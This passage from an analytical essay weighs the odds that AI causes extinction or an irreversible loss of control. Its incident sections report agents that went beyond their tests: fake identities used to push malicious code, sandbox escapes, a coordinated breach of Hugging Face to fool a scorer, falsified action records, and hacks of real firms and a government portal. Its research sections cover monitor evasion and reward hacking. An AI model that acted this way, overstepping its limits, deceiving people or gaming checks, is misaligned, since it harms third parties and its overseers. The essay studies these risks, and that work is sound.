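- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

We can treat this list as a staged model. For the four requirements alone to reduce the risk to one in a million, each would need a probability of only about 3%, given the others (0.032⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶). Such a low probability is hard to defend for all four, because an AI clever enough to run factories and power stations by itself would probably also be good at persuading people.

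Vermeer also writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident", meaning that killing everyone would take a long and deliberate effort by the AI. But he accepts that somebody might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities, and what it did would still be an accident on the human side. His analysis does count against a simpler kind of accident, in which a faulty program sets off one disaster with no follow-up. For example, a malfunction that started a nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, but probably not everyone.

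The first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, is open to dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. The RAND study cannot settle this, because it examined three known dangers and did not consider a world in which AI systems have run most of industry for decades and have uses for the remaining land and electricity.

The Existential Risk Observatory, in a reply to the study, argues that being numerous and scattered would protect people much less once an AI had permanent control. The AI could set some people against others, as regimes have done in many genocides, and it would have no deadline. People on a remote island might outlast an epidemic, but they would be less safe from a hostile power that could search for them for a thousand years. The Observatory assumes that control has been lost, so its argument doesn't show that extinction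 is likely. An AI in secure control might also have no reason to kill anyone. If the Observatory is right, though, most of the physical difficulty of causing extinction lies in gaining control.

### Chips, power and repair

AI's dependence on people could limit both outcomes. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly for this reason. The four researchers, from Google and two universities in Montreal, were responding to the same one-sentence statement as Omaar.

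They begin with three ways one species drives another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting it too heavily, or changing its environment. Greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. In the late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause an extinction that removed three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that current AI does none of these three things to us. It does not compete with people for energy, raw materials and chips, because people supply them.

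To manage without people, an AI would need fully automated mines, ships, power stations, chip factories and cable-laying, and the logistics to connect them. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, since robots improve more slowly than programs, which anyone can copy almost instantly. They call each major step a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. Until the last step, they say, a superintelligent AI would presumably want to preserve humanity because it would depend on us, much as we depend on the plants that make our oxygen.

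A runaway system would stop at once if it lost electricity, but it would decline slowly if it only lost its supply of new chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of its chips fail every year and nobody replaces them. It would have 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of them left after ten years and 12% after twenty. If it could run on a thousandth of its chips and keep the power on, it would last about 65 years. An AI that planned ahead would therefore have a strong reason not to kill its engineers before it could replace them. An AI that planned badly might not see this, but it would also be less likely to succeed.

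The comparison with plants is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues intend. People cannot live without plants, but they have cleared vast areas of forest, and plants have no say in what people do. An AI that needed human engineers would need enough of them to run its supply chains, but it would not need eight billion people or need any of them to be in charge. Its dependence on people is therefore a better argument against early extinction than against a loss of control.

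An AI might also get people to do the work. Richards and colleagues consider whether it could manipulate people into building power stations or deploying weapons. They recommend training and software to help people resist manipulation, as both already do against phishing emails. The advice is sensible, but they don't estimate how well these defences would work against an AI cleverer than a human swindler. The AI might not have to deceive anyone. Companies already build data centres for AI systems because they expect to make money from them.

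Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. It could survive in one region with only some of these. In principle, people could stop it by taking this infrastructure away, but they depend on much of it too. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. An emergency shutdown that large might stop the AI and still cause extreme harm, and that harm would be enough for the incident to count as a loss of control in the strict sense.

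People can also come to depend on AI. Gruetzemacher's examples of passive loss of control include people who have lost the skills to manage without it. The AI would still need electricity, but cutting the power might hurt people too much for anyone to do it.

### What thinking cannot do by itself

In a 2017 essay, Kelly explained why he doubts "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody could work out how the human body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on cells take days, months or years because cells grow at their own pace. Even if physicists were a thousand times cleverer, he writes, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

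Kelly expects simulations to help only up to a point. A simulation of a cell runs faster than the cell only because it leaves something out, so somebody has to check the result against a real cell. A simulation that included every molecule would run more slowly than the cell itself.

Intelligence can still reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a medical problem takes human researchers five years because it requires twenty rounds of experiments, each lasting three months. A brilliant AI could not shorten a round, but it might choose its experiments so well that it needed only five rounds and finished in 15 months. Even a much smarter AI would need at least one round, so it could not finish in less than three months.

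This is a good argument against stories in which an AI thinks for an afternoon and then invents an irresistible weapon. It is weaker where experiments are quick. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within seconds. Hacking requires no new physics, and neither does an AI copying itself or persuading people. An AI might therefore gain a great deal of control through existing technology, and the three threats in the RAND study do not depend on exotic inventions such as nanotechnology.

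Kelly also said there was no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, and that only the resources going into it were. That claim has held up poorly. By 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, people in Silicon Valley were debating whether progress was exponential or faster than exponential.

### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

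An AI that made itself much smarter might find ways around some of these obstacles. The case for rapid self-improvement usually starts from a future in which AI does all AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if nobody added more researchers or computing power.

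Their condition multiplies the strengths of the three links in the loop. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. By this measure, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate the third factor at about 6.5. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

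The threshold is easier to understand over a whole year. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. If AI that scores 7 points higher triples the research effort, efficiency triples again the following year, with no new staff or chips. If it more than triples the effort, progress speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

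4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

The 9% figure is an average over about two years, so the current figure could be as high as 15%. If the first eight points had each added 3% to productivity and the last eight had each added 15%, the total would be 1.03⁸ × 1.15⁸ ≈ 3.9, almost the same fourfold gain, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. There is some evidence of a recent rise. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

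The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithms for large models improve. The table shows what each estimate would imply if their other figures stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

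On the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But the 9% is probably too high, and research effort may recently have grown more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. These figures suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not started, but they are much too rough to show that it is far away.

Other bottlenecks could stop an acceleration. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If research needs experiments on that scale, cleverer AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. AI may also run short of good data, or improve only some parts of the process. If training a model involves two operations that each take half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times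 more efficient, training still needs 50.05% of the original computing power. The whole process becomes about twice as efficient, then stalls until somebody improves the other operation.

Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks with easily checked answers than in messier work. That would delay an AI that can run mines and power stations, but it would do less to delay one that can hack, because hacking is a software task with a clear test of success.

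People can also block construction. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe do exist, at least for large buildings that neighbours can see.

Two of the economists assessed the possible bottlenecks in a July research note published by METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems. They did not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

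Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines how long each round of AI improvement takes. Progress can speed up while the rounds get shorter, but a round cannot take less than some physical minimum. Suppose each round doubles an AI's abilities, the first takes twelve months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before it. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends with the fifth. That rules out an infinite explosion, but the AI would still double in ability every month after that, or about 4,000-fold a year.

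Some researchers doubt that hardware would constrain a runaway system at all. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, limits on hardware cannot prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. People still disagree about whether better software alone can do this.

### The physics of computing

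Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks most discussion of superintelligence ignores hardware. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) is about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (Appel, 2025) reproduces a passage in which he complains that people treat superintelligence and hardware improvements as abstract ideas for a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical".

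Part of his argument is that moving data limits computing speed. Nearly all computers store numbers in one place and calculate with them in another, so the processor often has to wait for numbers to arrive. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. If a task spends 60% of its time moving data and 40% calculating, an infinitely fast processor would complete it only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). Faster processors therefore bring smaller gains unless memory improves too.

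Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at Together AI, published a reply, and the two men debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks AI is nowhere near them. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his reply, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' calculating capacity, and running the finished models often uses less than 10%. He adds that the models of the time had been trained on older hardware, and that developers had not yet used the newest clusters of over 100,000 chips.

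Going from 20% to full use would multiply the available computing power by five, though the real gain would be smaller because some waiting is unavoidable. Reaching 50% would multiply it by 2.5. By the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, that would add 6.5 × ln 2.5, or about 6 points, to the capabilities index, which is more than a third of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Using the idle capacity that Fu describes could therefore raise capabilities substantially, but developers can make this gain only once.

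Both men may be right about chips, but people's safety depends on whether the ceiling on AI is below the level at which it becomes dangerous. The physics of memory cannot establish what that level is. It also cannot show that human-level intelligence is impossible, since human brains are physical too. At most, it could show that such intelligence is too expensive to reach with current kinds of chip.

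AI kept improving after Dettmers wrote. Todd notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after its predecessor, and Mythos, a model with dramatic hacking abilities, two months later. He thinks it is too early to say whether this was the start of an acceleration. Mythos is a single data point, and it may owe its abilities to an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic cannot keep repeating. If so, computing power limits how fast AI improves, but that limit did not stop Anthropic from building Mythos.

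### Whether any limit is firm enough

A physical limit can justify a probability of one in a million only if it is almost certain to hold for the whole century and the outcome cannot happen while it holds. The need for electricity is almost certain to hold, because no program can run without power, but an AI could escape everyone's control while the power stayed on. The need for electricity would prevent that only if somebody noticed in time, could cut the supply and was willing to accept the damage, and no law of physics guarantees any of this.

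The need for human labour is less certain to last, because companies are trying to reduce it. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that machines will be able to maintain themselves by 2100, and a 1% chance that they would then wipe out humanity. Those two figures alone give a risk of one in 2,000. The bottlenecks in AI research mostly slow progress, which would lower the risk of losing control but not remove it.

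The best physical reason to think extinction unlikely is that the human population is large and widely spread. If the chance of an irreversible loss of control this century is 1%, and some people would survive indefinitely in 99 out of 100 such cases, the chance of extinction is one in 10,000. For it to be one in a million, people would have to survive in 9,999 out of 10,000 cases. The RAND researchers tried to show that humanity is that hard to kill, but there were two threats they could not rule out.

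## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

The RAND researchers had to reason about an AI that nobody has built, but there is now also direct evidence about existing agents. In 2026, several agents attacked real people and organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The developers have documented some of these boundary violations in detail.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack. It gives an agent a simulated network and a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves the agent to work alone. In July 2026, it ran 122 of these tests on seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

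According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source program. It researched the program's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it was still trying to solve the test challenge. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert.

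The models overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models never overstepped in a combined 44 runs. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate would probably have been more than twice as high.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort. The ten runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent cases would be.

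The rate in ordinary use is almost certainly lower than 8%, because the test conditions pushed the rate up. Most people don't ask an agent to hack anything, and the public versions of these models have filters that AISI had removed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents overstepped in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. The test can't show how much lower the rate in ordinary use is, and even a low rate might produce many cases. At one ten-thousandth of AISI's rate, a million runs a day would produce about eight cases a day.

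### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face was much larger than anything in AISI's test. It grew out of ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. Before the incident, 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents found ways around both restrictions and set up a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks.

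OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend six days at the company examining the episode. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly.

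Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to cheat that produced the flag for any task. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

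The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and reached passwords and some internal data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. The security company ThreatDown relays that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with any public models or datasets. Most of the damage is reversible, because engineers can replace passwords and rebuild servers. But some agents put private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not delete any copies other people had made.

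The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agent's actions. These were aimed at the scorer, and Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

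Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early so that the group could see how the scoring worked, and some of the recruits did so. This bears on the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, and it is evidence against a strong drive for individual survival, at least in these models. But some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which is less reassuring about the rest of the argument.

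In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not run new experiments on the main model involved, an internal model that OpenAI never released, and they had to rely on AI tools to read most of the transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

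After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

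The three cases involved different models, which behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, extracted passwords and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
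- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Through one of them the model got into a security company. It had written early on that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped.

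No one intended any of these attacks on real organisations. The registry removed the package, and the companies can change their passwords, but they can't undo the exposure of their data. Anthropic says Claude never tried to copy itself elsewhere.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, so AISI's rate was about 1,900 times as high. The rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted failed attempts in one hard exercise and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across many kinds of test. The gap shows that neither rate is a good guide to how agents behave in general.

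Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This description is reasonable for the third case, though it also favours the company. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic itself thinks Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths to publish its package, whatever the model believed about its environment.

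### The Medicare portal and other cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on medicine hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It broke in after the portal blocked its access to some information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

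The harm was small. According to OpenAI's notification, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. The notification is among the documents the Australian government released on 23 November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes it. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

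The Medicare incident is harder for sceptics to dismiss than the Hugging Face incident, even though it did much less damage, because nobody had told the agent to hack. Sceptics can still blame missing safeguards, since this was an internal agent without the protections that OpenAI puts on its public models.

Google and Meta have had similar accidents. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest breach was in April. According to Axios, Meta disclosed after the Hugging Face attack that its models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. These brief accounts establish that the attacks were unintended, but not how much harm the attacks did or whether anyone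 could reverse it.

There are probably many more cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that when a parliamentary inquiry in Australia questioned OpenAI in October, the company had already told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026), a November article for lawyers, lists a case in which an agent altered another organisation's database. Altering a database is potentially more serious than reading one, because the owner can restore the old contents only if it has a good copy.

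The security company Manifold keeps a public list of harmful agent actions that the agents' operators did not intend. It had 59 entries at the end of October, covering July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Such a list can show that incidents happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many runs ended without one.

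The cases reported in November were minor. In one, an AI coding assistant at a company opened a file containing passwords in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»* reports that the assistant eventually pointed out the leak and advised its user to replace the passwords. The account comes from NordLayer, a security firm whose product observed the session.

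### How good the experimental evidence is

Incidents have no control group, but researchers have also run many experiments to test whether models have the traits that a loss of control would require. Two recent papers assess how strong this evidence is.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight such traits. They asked whether each study really measured the trait, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers separately scored every study on each question as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority decided. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as speculative. Mostly doubtful scores made a finding "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found the trait absent. Only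 mostly reasonable scores could make it "highly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies on each trait.

| Trait | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, several independent demonstrations |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
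| Copying itself without help | Speculative | Two studies that disagree |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The best study counts against it |

They rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall, and stress that this describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. The rating means that there is some supporting evidence but it has serious flaws, so the risk could be high or low. A sceptic who quoted it as "experts find loss of control only weakly plausible" would be misusing it.

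The review covers only systems released up to mid-2025, well before Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the sample probably over-represents alarming findings. They also count a loss of control whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is a much broader definition than irreversible loss.

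None of the 19 studies gave good evidence that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible experiment could do so for the most dangerous traits, because researchers would have to let a system cause real harm. The incidents of 2026 accidentally provided some evidence from outside the laboratory. AISI's agent tried to deceive a real maintainer, and the OpenAI agents cheated by breaking into a real company.

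The incidents also complicate the rating for situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is operating. The reviewers treat it as making a loss of control more likely, because a system that recognises a test can choose to behave well only during the test. But Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and a better understanding of its situation might have stopped it. Weak situational awareness can therefore make an accident more likely, even though it makes a deliberate takeover harder.

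### Whether a score can predict failures

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make a forecast from such traits. Criminologists often explain a crime by a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. Huang and colleagues likewise scored each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evading monitoring. They measured 13 traits with 29 sets of tests, then multiplied the three scores. A model with 0.5 on each would get 0.125 overall. If its score for evading monitoring fell to 0.1 and the other two stayed the same, the total would fall to 0.025.

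They then built 20 scenarios in which a model could pursue a harmful aim inside a sealed simulation, such as sabotaging a rival agent or hiding a second objective behind obedient answers. Each scenario had 20 versions, making 400 cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful aim and a second AI model that read the record afterwards did not notice.

Across 13 models, the correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, which means the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. For individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, or about 32% of the variation between individual results. The score is therefore a fairly good guide to which models are riskier, but a much worse guide to what a given model will do in a given situation.

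With a sample of only 13 models, the standard formula gives a wide 95% range for the 0.84 correlation, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Even that assumes the models are independent, although five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. The scenarios also combine the same traits that the score measures, so some correlation is unsurprising. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an old model, and a better one might have caught more of the failures. The study shows that simple tests can predict the results of elaborate ones, which would be useful to developers, but its biggest limitation is that nobody can check either kind of test against a real loss of control.

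GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, so AI will not necessarily become harder to control as it becomes more capable. However, Qwen models scored higher on misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before answering, which also made them more capable.

### From small failures to large ones

Boundary violations by AI agents have happened repeatedly, so they are not astronomically unlikely. None of the known incidents became an irreversible loss of control, and no experiment or list of incidents has measured how likely a violation is to become one.

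A record of contained incidents says less about that chance than one might expect. Suppose there have been 100 serious incidents, and each had an independent 2% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. The chance that none of them would is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%,

so a clean record would not be very surprising. It would be no surprise at all if the chance per incident were one in a billion. For an irreversible loss to be astronomically unlikely, the chance has to be lower still. If 100 such incidents happen every year for a century, there will be 10,000 of them, and each may have at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of escalating to keep the total at one in a million.

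Such a tiny chance would be reasonable if the 2026 incidents, however many there were, lacked something that a loss of control requires. To escape for good, an agent would probably have to copy itself to computers beyond its developer's reach and keep running while people tried to stop it. Anthropic found no attempt of this kind, and in AISI's test no agent tried to break out of the isolated machine it was running on. But several other ingredients of a loss of control were present at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents cooperated for days, broke into another company and tried to falsify their own records.

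On the sceptical reading, these incidents came from badly run tests. The developers had removed the usual safeguards, set sometimes impossible tasks, and left open connections that they believed were closed. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted. On this reading, an agent that overreaches to finish an assigned task is a nuisance that developers can address by setting better tasks, which makes it different from a system with plans of its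 own.

The same facts can also be read as a cause for worry. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI can be dangerous without hostile plans, and an agent that attacks strangers to complete a task is close to what they describe. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the three outside investigators went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, subtitled "It’s a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The fear is that later agents will have the same tendencies and more skill. OpenAI found that probing of its systems and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded some of the probing.

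The two readings differ most over what happens as models improve, and the evidence on that is mixed. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than the other models. In Anthropic's, the newest model was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three cases. Newer models could also be less inclined to overstep but more likely to succeed when they do. If each generation tried half as often but each attempt were three times as likely to succeed, successful attacks per run would still rise by half.

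Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations to also examine whether the agents involved would have gone further under different conditions. Researchers could put copies of the same model in a sealed replica of the incident, give them the chance to copy themselves or resist a shutdown, and count how often they take it. A few acceptances would show that the supposedly missing ingredient was present, though even a thousand refusals would not establish a one-in-ten-billion probability.

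The incidents should already have changed the minds of people whose low estimate rested on AI agents staying within their instructions. Sceptics who expected agents to break the rules, but relied on people being able to stop them, still have their reason for a low estimate.

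## How much control developers have in practice

Sceptics who expect AI agents to break rules can still argue that, unlike an asteroid, AI systems have people building and running them who would see trouble coming and stop it. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in 2014, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, replied that people would notice a machine getting out of hand. "And don't you think humans would then go about turning these computers off?" he asked. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes him approvingly in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, says developers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as engineers did with jet engines.

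Shermer also cites the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five things that must all happen before AI becomes a serious problem: people build human-level AI, it comes to understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts consuming resources, and people fail to pull the plug. A very low probability of all five depends heavily on people pulling the plug. If each of the first four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen in one case out of 16. For the probability of all five to be one in a million, people could fail to pull the plug in only about one in 62,500 of those cases.

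### Agar's argument from batteries

The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a more detailed case for optimism in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, but he thinks it is rational to expect solutions to some unsolved problems and not to others. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could make a battery good for 600, but designers could get there by continuing the kind of work they were already doing. By contrast, no existing trend leads towards fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. Agar thinks controlling AI is like the battery problem, because he expects the solution to come from progress in AI itself. Slowing that progress would therefore delay the solution.

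Agar was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who he thinks conflates two claims. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to wipe out humanity, and the second is that progress in AI is likely to produce one that wants this. In Agar's view, Bostrom's stories of machines that get around every restriction support only the first claim. Agar rejects the second because he expects machines to acquire the ability to act on goals little by little, which would give people many chances to correct them. If a faulty floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, for example, somebody will fix it. He also expects AI systems to keep one another in check. He calls the remaining risk "low" without giving a number, and says it is good that some people worry about it, just as it is good that some worry about alien invasion.

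Agar was right that AI agents would arrive gradually and start out clumsy, but he was too optimistic about fixing them. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code. A modern model's behaviour comes from training, so there are no such lines to rewrite. In September 2026 an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training and put questions to an outside chatbot. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would abandon the model even though its training "already correctly penalised this behaviour". More training might have removed the behaviour, but OpenAI chose not to rely on that.

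The comparison with batteries also leaves out that AI systems keep changing. A control method that works on this year's systems may not work on next year's, so control methods have to improve at least as fast as the systems do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worries that they won't. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports his view that AI may help improve pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, as early as 2027. Development could then outpace the techniques for understanding and supervising models.

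### How long it takes to notice

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's account, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, OpenAI discovered its agents' part in it on 20 July, at least a week after the attack, and moved to shut them down. OpenAI made its role public before the end of the month and published its full technical report on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

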